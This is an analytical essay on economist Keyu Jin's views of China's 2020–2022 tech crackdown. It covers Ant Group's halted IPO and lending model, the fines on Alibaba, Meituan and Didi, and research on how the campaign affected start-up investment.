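# Keyu Jin on China's 2020–2022 tech crackdown and its effect on private innovation

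## The crackdown and Keyu Jin's account of the Chinese economy

In the tech crackdown of November 2020 to 2022, Chinese regulators investigated and fined the country's internet companies, halted listings and issued new rules. It began when they stopped the initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) of Ant Group, a payments and lending firm. It spread to private education firms and to platform companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Didi, which earn money by connecting users, sellers or drivers online. In *China bets on common prosperity*, a December 2021 column, Keyu Jin counted 20 to 30 major regulatory steps in that year alone. Regulators acted on grounds of antitrust, data security and social equality, sometimes all three at once, and in Ant's case also financial risk. The companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The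 Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview with the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks the campaign did little or no good and badly hurt investors' confidence.

Jin is an economist who has been explaining the crackdown to Western audiences since 2021. Jin was born and raised in Beijing, went to a New York high school as an exchange student at fourteen, and then took three economics degrees at Harvard. Jin then held a tenured post at the London School of Economics (LSE) for 15 years, and has been a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) since 2025. The HKUST Institute for Financial Research's *Keyu Jin* page also lists work with the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's bank regulator, and seats on the boards of Richemont and Jardine Matheson. Penguin Random House published the book that made Jin's general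 argument, *The New China Playbook: Beyond Socialism and Capitalism*, in May 2023.

The dates of Jin's statements matter because the emphasis has shifted. In a December 2021 column for the opinion service Project Syndicate, written while the campaign was still running, Jin called regulatory action "both necessary and welcome". By 2023, Jin was talking about lost confidence and poor execution. Three interviews date from that year, around the book's publication: Project Syndicate's *Keyu Jin Says More…* in May, one with the business publication The Wire China, and a long podcast conversation with Kaiser Kuo, The China Project's *Parsing out China's political economy*. In 2025, Jin gave a talk on 23 July, the World Bank's *A Book Talk with Keyu Jin* (2025), and an interview in August, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Keyu Jin*. The latest statement is an April 2026 commentary, *Keyu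 Jin assesses China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, which opens with the puzzle of why China's growth keeps slowing while its technology advances quickly.

### The mayor economy

All of these rest on Jin's view that China combines political centralization with economic decentralization, a system Jin calls the mayor economy. The phrase was already in use in China, and in Mandarin it sounds almost the same as "market economy". "Mayor" is used loosely here and also covers provincial governors, party secretaries and village chiefs.

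The central government sets a goal, which for a long time was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a number that anyone could observe and compare. Beijing lets local officials decide how to meet the goal but controls their careers. It can promote, demote or jail them, as Jin told the World Bank audience. An ambitious mayor therefore tries to beat the growth figure of the city next door. Private firms are typically more productive than state-owned ones, and they bring jobs, investment and tax revenue, so the mayor benefits from finding promising ones and helping them get cheap land, permits, bank loans, suppliers and recruits.

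Jin argues that a mayor has reason not to squeeze a good firm, because it would move to a neighbouring region and help a rival official's record. Beijing also rotates officials before they become too embedded in local networks. Jin told The China Project in 2023 that this happens every two to three years, while the figure in the 2025 talk was about every five.

Hefei, a provincial capital that Jin puts at five million people, is the usual example. The electric-car maker NIO was nearly bankrupt when the city government invited it to move its headquarters there. By Jin's figures, Hefei took a 25 percent stake, got NIO loans from six state banks and helped to organise its supply chain. Within a year production grew 81 percent, and the company's market value rose from $4 billion to $100 billion at its peak. The city sold its stake within the year at a large profit. The case illustrates the mechanism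 well, but it was selected as an example and is little evidence of how often such investments succeed. Jin readily admits that officials have wasted money on companies that failed ("what do local officials know about picking companies?").

The evidence on solar panels is broader. Industrial policies for solar began in 13 cities in 2005 and spread to more than 100. At the World Bank, Jin showed maps, based on research by LSE colleagues, on which the cities with these policies were largely the ones where production and patents grew fastest. The maps don't rule out the possibility that those cities were better suited to solar to begin with. Jin also concedes some serious drawbacks: local protectionism, local debt, and about 80 cities that each want their own brand of electric car.

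This arrangement is awkward for private companies because local help depends on what Beijing happens to reward. Local officials change their behaviour quickly when those incentives change, and Jin gives pollution as an example. For some years the central government asked for cleaner air, but local officials did very little because it would have slowed growth. Then Beijing started to penalise them for failing, and within a few years, Jin told the Lex Fridman Podcast, the skies over the capital were blue.

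### Innovation first, regulation afterwards

New industries also benefited from the timing of regulation. Jin says China lets companies innovate first and regulates them later to avoid slowing them down, whereas Europe writes the rules first and leaves companies to work around them.

Jin's example of what can go wrong is peer-to-peer lending, in which people lent money to strangers through websites, without a bank in between. Jin's description of China's shadow banking (lending outside the ordinary banking system) suggests why there was demand for these sites. State banks dominated finance and preferred to lend to state companies, small firms were desperate for credit, and savers earned very little on deposits. Jin told The Wire China that the peer-to-peer platforms embodied innovation without regulation. Two years later, Jin said that some of the period's financial inventions had been very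 helpful and others disastrous.

If regulators wait, a company that grows up in a legal gap may be enormous by the time anybody closes it, and the late correction then affects many customers and investors. Jin sees the crackdown partly in this light. In her account, legal boundaries had been unclear, people with the right connections or an eye for loopholes had made a lot of money, and the government was now turning its attention to consumers and their data. That seems a fair account of why some regulation was due, but it is less convincing on why so much of it arrived at once. Jin's explanation in the same 2023 interview was that the policies "were meant to come out with a big bang", so that everyone would take notice, and that technocratic errors did some of the damage.

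Jin distinguishes between a strong state and weak institutions, which helps explain why a country with better courts and clearer law might have managed the crackdown more gently. The Chinese state is strong in that it can mobilise resources quickly and choose who bears losses. By Jin's count, China built 4 million charging stations for electric vehicles, against 140,000 in the United States. The government can tell a group of people to take a loss, "and that's it".

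The weakness is in law, corporate governance and the protection of intellectual property. Asked in 2025 about starting a business in China, Jin said she admired the speed but "would not feel safe". She said that bankruptcy law offers little protection, owners may be jailed if their companies are badly run, competitors copy good ideas, and an unscrupulous competitor may send the police after a rival. She added that she was not worried about expropriation.

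Jin argues that in the early decades a capable state could partly make up for all this. A mayor, for example, could find a firm the loan that a working credit market would have supplied. Jin thinks that stage is over and that an economy that depends on innovation needs firmer law, deeper capital markets and a government willing to stop meddling. Jin doesn't put it this sharply, but an official who grants a favour can take it back, and a firm that has relied on favours then has no court to turn to.

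### When Beijing turns on an industry

On Jin's model, when the central government decides that an industry has grown too powerful, local officials should fall into line, because the people who control their promotion have changed what they want. A mayor who courted a platform company last year gains nothing by defending it now. Firms can escape a greedy mayor by moving to another city, but moving does not protect them from a national regulator. Once Beijing relents, local help should return quickly, though it will go to whichever industries Beijing then favours. Jin described roughly this pattern to Project Syndicate in May 2023, saying that local governments were working to bolster private innovators in quantum computing, artificial intelligence and electric vehicles, while financial technology and platform businesses "may never recapture their former glory".

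Private-sector confidence is harder to restore. It is the willingness of owners and investors to commit money given what they expect the government to do, and the mayor economy doesn't help them predict Beijing's next move. Jin told The Wire China that competition among mayors keeps China from becoming an exploitative state, but her argument applies only to exploitation by mayors, who answer to the central government. Nobody in the model competes with the central government, rotates its leaders or offers a mistreated company somewhere else in China to go.

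Jin's argument that the government can't do without private business is a partial reply. According to figures in the same interview, private firms provide 80 percent of employment and 60 or 70 percent of output. Jin took the friendlier policies of 2023 as evidence that the leadership knew this, and it very likely did. But this dependence restrains the government only once the economy is doing badly. An investor who had foreseen in 2020 that Beijing would change its mind by 2023 would still have had good reason not to invest until then.

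In May 2023 Jin said that restoring confidence would take "a credible long-term government commitment" to supporting private innovators. A credible commitment is a promise people believe because breaking it would be difficult for whoever made it or would harm them. Jin did not explain what would make breaking such a promise harmful to the Chinese leadership. When The Wire China asked about the political side, Jin wondered how entrepreneurs might get a voice in economic policy and saw no sign of it yet.

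George Magnus, a former chief economist of the bank UBS who is now at Oxford University's China Centre, criticizes the book on this point. Magnus (2024) accepts in *China's Economy* that the reform era combined strong government with lively private firms, but argues that Jin doesn't properly deal with the harsher business climate under Xi Jinping or the state's refusal to accept market outcomes. He thinks that without believable plans for governance, Jin's hopes amount to little more than a wishlist. His objection seems right about the crackdown, because a handful of private companies had won very large markets, and a model built on mayors can't predict how much private success Beijing will tolerate.

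Magnus reports that economists disagree about how much of China's later weakness to blame on lost confidence. Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute blames Xi's recent policies and doubts that Xi can repair the damage. Zongyuan Zoe Liu and Michael Pettis think the growth model was failing well before those policies, and Pettis regards tighter political control as a result of that failure rather than its cause. Jin's own explanation has changed. In May 2023, she told Project Syndicate that demand was too weak, mainly because private firms had lost confidence. By July 2025, she saw the collapse in real estate as the real driver of the slowdown.

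### The charge of bias

Some people think Jin is too kind to Beijing. Kuo, a sympathetic interviewer, raised this criticism in 2023 and said that those who make it inevitably mention her father, Jin Liqun, a former vice minister of finance and the first president of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Critics could also point out that the state newspaper China Daily ran a version of the December 2021 column within weeks of its first appearance, under the title *New paradigm for economic development* (Jin, 2021).

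Jin told The China Project of being considered too pro-Western in China and too pro-China in the West. Jin thinks Western coverage focuses on a narrow set of issues, so in Western media Jin tries to "overcorrect a little bit of that bias" and dwells on what the West has got wrong. The book gives more space to failures, and its account of the financial system is unflattering. Jin's answer is candid, but overcorrection is still a slant that readers of the interviews may want to allow for. The family connection is not evidence for or against Jin's account of how mayors behave. The book's reception was not uniformly suspicious. The Irish Times' *Three new perspectives on China's global ambitions* (2023) recommended it as the best place to start for understanding the country today.

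Indermit Gill, who hosted the 2025 talk at the World Bank, was blunter. Gill called Jin "a super elite", found the book very positive, and asked how anyone could know that it was correct. Jin cited academic research and much time spent with entrepreneurs and local governments. Gill then challenged the book's claim that Chinese markets for goods, capital and labour run on supply and demand. Gill accepted this for goods but said the government was heavily involved in land, credit and the movement of workers. Jin agreed that the state still played a large role, but maintained that the misallocation of capital had declined over the years. This is a significant concession about the conditions for private innovation, because a firm that needs the state's land and credit from state banks depends on official goodwill long before a regulator opens a case.

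## Ant Group and Jack Ma

For years Ant Group had plenty of official goodwill. Its founder Jack Ma, a former English teacher who had also built Alibaba, had close ties to some senior officials, and the country was proud of his success. Around 2015 the central bank tried to regulate Ant's payments and investment business. According to the Reuters investigation *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020), Ma went over the bank's head to the central government, and the bank later dropped the plan. Ant denied that Ma had bypassed anyone.

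### From the speech to the fine

On 24 October 2020 Ma spoke at a financial forum in Shanghai that some of China's most senior regulators were due to attend. People close to him had urged him to soften the speech, but he refused. He said that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. He also doubted that the Basel Accords, the international rules for banks, were the right "medicine" for China (South China Morning Post, 2020). In a gentler passage, he compared the state banks to big rivers and said that the country also needed "ponds, creeks and small channels" (Caixin, 2020). Jin makes much the same complaint about Chinese finance.

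Ant was about to hold the largest IPO in history. It planned to raise $34.4 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, at a valuation that China Daily put at about $315 billion, and trading was due to start on 5 November. On 2 November, four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for online lending. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) states that, after the summons and a change in the regulatory environment, Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing.

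The restructuring took more than two years. The regulators' plan of April 2021, which Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) translated, had five parts. Ant had to:

- separate its loans from its payments app, Alipay, and compete fairly in payments;
- bring its credit-scoring business within the law and collect less personal data;
- become a financial holding company, with all its financial businesses under supervision;
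- correct its lending, insurance and investment business and reduce its leverage;
- shrink its money market fund, Yu'e Bao.

Ma also lost control of the company, although that was not on this list. In January 2023 Ant announced a change that would cut his voting rights from more than 50 percent to 6.2 percent, according to DW's *China* (2023). A few days earlier, regulators had approved new capital for Ant's consumer-lending unit, under a plan that made a company owned by the Hangzhou government the unit's second-largest shareholder, as TechNode (2023) reported.

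On 7 July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million). They also said the wider campaign was drawing to a close, Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. Caixin (2023) listed offences in areas including corporate governance, consumer protection and money-laundering controls. The fine equalled roughly two months of Ant's profit at its early 2020 rate. A day later Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at $78.5 billion, down from $280 billion in 2020, based on figures in Fortune (2023).

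Ma had meanwhile dropped out of public life. In the weeks after the halt he asked to see at least two people in Xi Jinping's inner circle, and both refused. He later wrote to Xi offering to spend the rest of his life on rural education, according to a government source in Dawn's *Jack Ma, Trump and Xi* (2021), a Reuters report. When people spotted him on Mallorca in October 2021, Alibaba's market value rose by as much as $42 billion. Fortune (2024) still called his December 2024 speech at Ant's twentieth anniversary a rare appearance, but two months later he attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Ant has not revived the original listing. In May 2025 it was considering a separate Hong Kong listing for its overseas arm, according to Caixin's *Ant Group Has Passed Hong Kong IPO Waiting Period* (2025).

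### Was Ant doing a bank's work?

Asked about Ma on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2025, Jin gave a regulatory explanation and a political one. The regulatory explanation is that Ant "was doing banking jobs without being regulated like a bank", which raised questions of financial stability and gave strong grounds for stopping the IPO. Jin added that the West had not fully told the public about such details. That complaint is hard to accept, since Zhai and colleagues published the key figures about Ant's lending two days after the halt.

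Those figures came from Ant Group's prospectus of 27 October 2020. Ant had two main consumer loan products. Huabei worked much like a credit card inside Alipay, and Jiebei offered short-term loans for larger purchases. About 500 million people had used them in the previous year. Ant's software scored each borrower and proposed a credit limit to one of about 100 partner banks. The bank made its own assessment, using Ant's scores and its own data "where available", and accepted, changed or rejected the proposal. If it accepted, the bank supplied the money. Ant monitored the loan, collected the repayments and took a share of the bank's interest as a technology fee. Ant's own small-loan companies funded a small portion of the lending, and sold most of that to investors as securities.

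By June 2020 Ant had arranged 1,732 billion yuan of outstanding consumer loans and roughly 400 billion yuan of loans to small businesses. Banks and other investors held about 98 percent of the total, and Ant kept the remaining 36.2 billion yuan on its own books. Yet credit brought in 28.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2020, or 39 percent of Ant's revenue. Only 1.4 billion yuan of this was net interest on Ant's own lending.

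So Jin's description is half right. Ant did a bank's work in picking borrowers, suggesting terms and chasing late payers, but it mostly did not fund the loans or bear the losses, and it told investors that its approach was "not to take credit risk ourselves". This is arguably more worrying than what Jin describes, because a bank that lends carelessly loses its own money, whereas Ant would have lost some fees and, on most loans, none of the principal. The loans were not in bad shape. The share more than 30 days overdue peaked at about 3 percent in May 2020, during the pandemic, and then fell. The risk for regulators was Ant's incentive to keep lending, on a scale that could hurt many banks at once.

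Supervision was also thin. *China Fintech* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that online microlenders were overseen by local finance offices, which were poorly equipped for companies of this size. The draft rules of 2 November would have moved licensing to the national banking regulator and required a microlender to put up at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank.

Suppose Ant and a bank jointly lend someone 100 yuan, split at Ant's overall average of 2 yuan from Ant and 98 from the bank. If the borrower repays nothing, Ant loses 2 yuan. Under the draft rules, Ant would have to put up 30 yuan and the bank 70, so the same default would cost Ant fifteen times as much.

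Ant would also have needed more capital behind its share. Under the draft, a microlender could borrow up to the value of its net equity from banks and shareholders, and up to four times its net equity through bonds and securitised loans. If Ant borrowed the maximum from both sources, the 30 yuan would consist of 5 yuan of its own equity, 5 from banks and shareholders, and 20 from bonds and securitised loans.

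If all of Ant's consumer loans had counted as joint loans, its share would have been about 520 billion yuan, roughly fourteen times the loans on its books, and it would have needed at least 87 billion yuan of equity to back that share. Ant had 215 billion yuan of equity, so the rule would not necessarily have ruined it. But investors had valued Ant as a technology business that collected fees, and the rule would have made it a large lender.

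The rule covered joint loans but not referrals, so Ant could avoid it by sending the borrower to a bank, letting the bank lend all 100 yuan, and charging a fee for the referral. An analyst quoted in Caixin's *Only Four of China’s Hundreds of Online Microlenders Meet New Requirements* (2020) expected some lenders to move in this direction, though it was less profitable. Under this arrangement, Ant would have had nothing at stake in the loan, which a regulator worried about careless lending would not want.

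Regulators pursued the idea even after Ma had gone quiet. According to Bloomberg's *China Imposes Further Caps on Online Lending Amid Clampdown*, a later rule required platforms to fund 30 percent of joint loans from January 2022 and limited how much each bank could lend alongside any one platform. This is good evidence that the concern was real and not an excuse to target Ma. The November draft was also not aimed at Ant alone. More than 200 online lenders operated across provinces, and only four, including Ant's, already had the 5 billion yuan of capital the draft required.

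### Why the halt came when it did

The timing is a problem for the regulatory explanation. Regulators had been able to read about Ant's lending in its filings since late August. Fortune (2020) reported that in September the central bank had named Ant among the companies that stricter rules on financial holdings would cover. In October, Lufax, a competitor, had told investors that regulators wanted lenders to fund 20 to 30 percent of joint loans. Ant said it did not know the details of the draft until 2 November. The draft also gave companies three years to comply, which does not suggest an emergency.

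Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* argues that stopping the sale spared investors a loss, because Ant's shares would have slumped once they understood the new rules. This is the best defence of the halt and a sensible reason not to let trading begin, but it is a much better reason to have warned investors before the company set its price and started taking orders on 27 October. Euromoney also asks why the regulators waited until the last minute.

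Jin offers a political explanation. She told the podcast that one could argue capital controls politics in the United States, while in China "it has to be the other way around". She said business people must not try to become more powerful than the political class. On this view, Ma's offence was to seek influence and attention, which he did very conspicuously by publicly attacking the regulators days before a record share sale.

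The reporting supports the view that the speech was the trigger, but nearly all of it relies on anonymous sources. Zhai and colleagues interviewed about a dozen officials, executives and investors, and half said the speech had caused the escalation. In their account, furious regulators compiled critical reports on Ant, the State Council's general office sent Xi and other leaders a report on public reaction to the speech, and the leaders then ordered an investigation. Some reports described the public mood as hostile to Ma, but Caixin had found social media users applauding him, so the leaders may have received a biased account. A week later, Reuters (2020) relayed a Wall Street Journal story, attributed to unnamed Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter, that Xi had personally decided to stop the listing.

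In February 2021 the Journal reported another motive. Investigators had found well-connected shareholders behind layers of investment vehicles, some linked to families Xi saw as potential rivals. One early investor was a firm whose partners included a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin. The Journal's sources were officials and government advisers who knew of the inquiry, according to SinoInsider's *In Jack Ma’s Ant IPO, Political and Economic Problems Intertwine for Xi* (2021). Euromoney thought the story "well-sourced" but said it felt like spin by officials. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, Ma had met Donald Trump in New York in January 2017 without Beijing's approval and promised a million American jobs. Four people close to Alibaba called the meeting a turning point for the worse.

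These accounts largely agree that the speech mattered, but they are weaker evidence of what Xi was thinking, and they describe different motives. An on-the-record statement gives Jin's general point better support. In the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, which followed a meeting with Ant on 26 December 2020, Pan said the talks were mainly meant to make Ant carry out the Communist Party's guidelines, including preventing "disorderly capital expansion". Ant was also to fit its growth into "the big picture of national development". The newsletter Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* called Pan's demands "too technical to be persecution". Most of them were technical, but Pan presented them as a matter of obedience to the Party as well as of sound finance.

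The two explanations are therefore compatible. Ant's lending explains why regulators wanted new rules, and the speech is the most likely reason they acted that week. The speech's likely effect on the timing was what alarmed other companies, because a founder can prepare for a draft regulation but can't easily predict which remark will bring it forward.

### Whether a quiet entrepreneur is safe

Jin's practical advice from the case was to keep your head down, make money, give some of it away and work with the government. She quoted a Chinese saying that the tallest tree gets the most wind. Asked whether someone could still be the richest person in China without clashing with the state, she answered "Absolutely" and said many other billionaires were doing fine.

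Ma's career only partly fits this advice. His connections and fame protected Ant from regulators for years before they became a liability, so an entrepreneur who had stayed quiet from the start might never have built the company. The Journal's February 2021 report is also a problem for Jin, because if Xi objected to the families who stood to profit from Ant, they would still have been shareholders even if Ma had given a polite speech in Shanghai.

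A few minutes earlier in the same interview, Jin described weak legal protection, rivals who call the police, and jail for owners whose companies are badly run. Jin offered no figures on how common these dangers are, but an owner doesn't have to be famous to face them. A rival has a motive to attack any business that takes its customers, and an obscure owner who is taken to a police station has fewer contacts to ask for help. Jin also mentioned rivals who spread false rumours, which a founder who avoids publicity may find difficult to answer.

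Keeping quiet probably lowers the risk of offending the national leadership, though Jin said only that people who follow the advice are "kind of okay". Jin's remedy for the other risks is a very good relationship with the local government, which Jin described as "a lot of work". This is in tension with the advice to avoid influence, since an owner who is close to the officials who control permits, loans and the police has a good deal of influence.

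## The 2021 campaign against Alibaba, Didi and other platforms

After halting Ant's listing, regulators turned to the way platform companies treated merchants, competitors and personal data. On 7 February 2021 China's Anti-Monopoly Guidelines for the Platform Economy took effect. They restricted discriminatory pricing, acquisitions, and the platforms' habit of favouring their own products. The antitrust authority then punished two of the largest companies:

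- On 10 April it fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform.
- On 8 October it fined Meituan, the largest food-delivery company, 3.44 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position.

The two fines came to $3.3 billion, according to Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022). The platforms also pulled back from investing in other companies. Rong, Sokol and colleagues' *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023) records that Tencent cut its stake in the online retailer JD.com from 17 to 2.3 percent in December 2021, and that ByteDance closed its strategic investment department a month later.

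The Alibaba fine is fairly easy to defend. A merchant who depends on Alibaba's shoppers can hardly refuse an exclusive deal, so a rival platform struggles to find goods to sell even if it charges less. Zhang criticizes the authorities for acting so late. In a March 2024 interview, Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, she said that they had let Alibaba and Tencent buy up other firms for more than a decade with little scrutiny. Many of these firms raised money abroad through a legal structure that got around China's limits on foreign investment. Nobody was sure that the structure was lawful, so officials avoided reviewing mergers that involved it.

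### Didi's New York listing

Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and, according to Geopolitical Monitor, raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review. The CAC stopped Didi from registering new users and had its app removed from app stores. The Internet Governance Project reported that the stated purpose was to guard against "national data security risks" and protect the public interest.

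Fortune (2021) relayed press reports that, in the weeks before the listing, CAC officials had questioned the security of Didi's network, worried about sensitive information on its maps, and cautioned it to wait until it had finished an internal review. Didi said it had never received an explicit warning. The CAC had never stopped an overseas listing before and technically had no power to do so.

The legal basis was also thin. The CAC relied on review measures from June 2020, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, require operators of critical infrastructure to consider the security risks of network products and services. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *The Didi Case and the Party's Influence over Data Enforcement* points out that the measures dealt with what such operators buy, and concludes that the investigation looks like retaliation against Didi for ignoring the CAC's advice.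 During the year-long review, Didi lost almost 80 percent of its value and had to leave the New York exchange. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan, more than 4 percent of its annual revenue, according to Brussee's *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector*. The CAC did not fully explain the fine, citing national security. Didi could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

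The political economist Lizhi Liu argued in China Focus' *Didi and China's Data Regulation* (2021) that Didi's case was not especially unusual. Regulators had banned apps over personal data before, and the new rules did not target one firm or entrepreneur. The CAC soon extended its inquiry to other companies, including the truck-hailing operator Full Truck Alliance. This is good evidence against the idea that Beijing had a grudge against Didi, but it would not have reassured other companies. The 2020 measures covered network equipment and services, and nothing in them suggested that they could ruin a share sale.

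Jin does not mention Didi in the December 2021 column, in the 2023 interviews with Project Syndicate and The Wire China, or in the 2025 Lex Fridman Podcast discussion of Jack Ma and regulation. That is a pity, because Didi is a much harder case for Jin's defence than Alibaba.

### The December 2021 defence

In her column, Jin presented the campaign as part of common prosperity, the leadership's slogan for narrowing inequality and restraining excessive or illegitimate income. She described the goal as a large middle class, better opportunities for everyone and more considerate companies. In her account, China would attack only "unfair" sources of inequality, such as entry barriers, excessive monopoly power and legal loopholes, and would not copy Europe's welfare states.

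In an excerpt from her 2024 book *High Wire*, Zhang notes that the richest 1 percent of Chinese people held 30 percent of the country's wealth in 2020. But she also reports that the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette object that the inequality and the gaps in regulation had existed for years. They think the leadership acted when it did because a Party congress was approaching and the campaign let officials show their loyalty.

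Jin also defended the action against private tutoring. She compared tutoring to a theatre where a few people stand up for a better view, so everyone else has to stand too and nobody sees any better. This is a reasonable argument for limiting tutoring, but in July 2021 the government went much further and made tutoring companies give up their core business and re-register as non-profits. Investors in other industries could see that the state was willing to abolish a lawful business's profits by decree.

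Jin argued that Beijing was not attacking private business in general, pointing out that Chinese companies made 407 public listings in 2021 and that over 83 percent of the companies were private. Listings by at least 338 private firms are evidence against an indiscriminate attack, but they are much weaker evidence of confidence. A company usually lists after years of growth, so the 2021 listings mostly reflect decisions that founders and investors made well before the crackdown. If the count includes New York listings, it also includes Didi, one of the campaign's targets. Jin gave no figure for earlier years, and a high private share is unsurprising in an economy where most firms are private.

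Jin then addressed the fear that regulation would kill innovation, replying that Chinese entrepreneurs want more than money and hope to become important and "glorify one's ancestors". But in August 2025 she told the Lex Fridman Podcast that she had rarely seen people as "obsessed with making money" as the Chinese, and that financial reward drives innovation in China more than the love of knowledge does. The two statements are compatible, since people can want both honour and money, but their emphasis is nearly opposite. Jin's 2021 argument also leaves out investors. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, need to sell those shares at a profit, usually through a takeover or a listing, and the campaign made both more difficult.

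Jin's most promising argument was that for every unhappy billionaire there were many "happy millionaires" who would welcome limits on the tech giants. Some investors agreed. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021), Zhou Xiang of the investment bank China Renaissance said that venture capitalists had been dropping deals because they feared a tech giant would enter the same market, and that antitrust rules had eased that fear.

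There is also American evidence that restraining dominant firms can help small ones. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) examines the closure of several US antitrust field offices in 2013. After the closures, venture capitalists invested less in start-ups in the areas that lost offices, especially in concentrated industries, and start-ups there later innovated less. Rong and colleagues tested whether restraining dominant firms helped small ones in China.

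### Did the smaller firms gain?

Rong and colleagues collected data on 19,196 start-ups and 16,984 investments in 168 industries, from February 2020 to January 2022. They classed 41 industries as exposed to the guidelines because Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence there, and used the other 127 as a comparison group. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they subtracted the change in the comparison group after February 2021 from the change in the exposed industries. They assumed that both groups would have changed similarly without the guidelines, as they had before February 2021. They excluded investments by the six platforms because the guidelines restricted those directly.

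The monthly averages per industry in their 2023 working paper were as follows.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| New companies, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 |
| New companies, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 |

The final version, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, appeared in *Management Science* in 2025. According to the summary by Rong, Sokol and colleagues in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 percent relative to other industries, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37 percent. Most of the damage was to early-stage funding. New founders also tended to avoid business models that resembled those of the big platforms, perhaps so as not to attract regulators later.

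This is strong evidence against the happy millionaires, at least in the first year. When the researchers repeated the analysis 500 times with 41 industries picked at random each time, the average effect was close to zero. Removing the industries hit by the tutoring rules hardly changed the result for investment. The result for new companies is less certain. It shrank when they removed those industries, and was only marginally significant when they compared the exposed industries with the most similar ones. Three of the four authors have done sponsored research or consulting for technology companies, including Ant, Tencent and ByteDance, but that doesn't explain these results.

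The table also suggests a milder effect than investors fleeing. Investment in the exposed industries fell by only 0.35 deals a month, which is not statistically significant. About four-fifths of the gap between these industries and others arose because investment in the others grew. Some of the money may have moved there, in which case the comparison overstates how much investment China lost as a whole, although it still shows that platform industries missed a boom. The number of new companies fell by half in the exposed industries, but it also fell by a third in the others, so the guidelines can't easily account for the whole decline.

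One likely reason antitrust would help American start-ups and hurt Chinese ones is that the American study concerns the steady presence of a local enforcer, while China's rules arrived during a sudden national campaign. A start-up gains if the law stops a giant from bullying it, but its investors also have to consider what regulators will do once it grows large. In China, the giants were often also the companies that start-ups hoped would buy or fund them.

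Zhang was even more critical in her March 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, which The Strategist republished. She said that the campaign had failed to encourage new competitors and seemed to have entrenched the existing ones, while driving capital away from consumer technology and towards "hard tech" that the state preferred. Rong and colleagues' findings support most of this, but the claim about entrenchment is more of an inference, because they counted new firms and investments rather than market shares, and Zhang gave no market shares in the interview either. She had been more positive in 2022, when she wrote that the campaign appeared to have restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation.

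### The "99 percent" collapse

In September 2024, the Financial Times reported, using data from the research firm IT Juzi, that the number of companies founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Only 260 had been recorded so far in 2024, and *China's startup scene is dead as investors pull out* (Jason Ma, 2024) described a 99 percent decline.

IT Juzi's founder, Wen Feixiang, rejected this use of the data within days, saying that the firm selects which companies to include and often adds new ones late (Xu 2024, *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*). A start-up founded in 2023 might therefore not appear until much later, so the data undercount new companies in recent years. Rong and colleagues' work also shows how selective the list is, with 7,484 new companies in IT Juzi and 19,196 in a second database for the same two years. Late recording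 may well explain part of the fall in the table above, too. It affects Rong and colleagues' main result less, as long as the delays were similar in both groups of industries.

Li Jinxiang of the data platform Rhino Data gave Xu two other figures. New company registrations rose by 48 percent between 2018 and 2023, to about 10 million, while the number of firms receiving private equity money fell by 36 percent, to 12,666. The first figure is a poor measure of innovation because it would cover all new companies, not only technology start-ups. The second, probably the most useful of all these figures, shows a serious decline in funding but nothing close to the disappearance of Chinese start-ups.

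### Other reasons for the fall in funding

Fundraising had started to weaken before the crackdown. According to Preqin figures in Jason Ma's article, funds that raise yuan took in nearly $125 billion at their peak in 2017 and $5.38 billion in 2024 up to September. The blogger yiqinfu writes in *No, the Chinese Start-Up World Is Not Collapsing* that Chinese funds were in difficulty by 2018. Dollar funds peaked at $17.3 billion in 2022, when most of the crackdown was over, and raised less than $1 billion over the same part of 2024. The crackdown alone does not explain the timing of either peak, though foreign investors may have been slow to react.

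Some of the earlier decline has identifiable causes. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, found that independent venture funds invested less in industries more exposed to the US–China trade war, while government funds did not pull back. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, found that a data law China passed in 2016 and began to enforce in 2017 had a sizeable negative effect on venture investment. That law came years before the crackdown, which makes it harder to treat regulation and the crackdown as the same thing.

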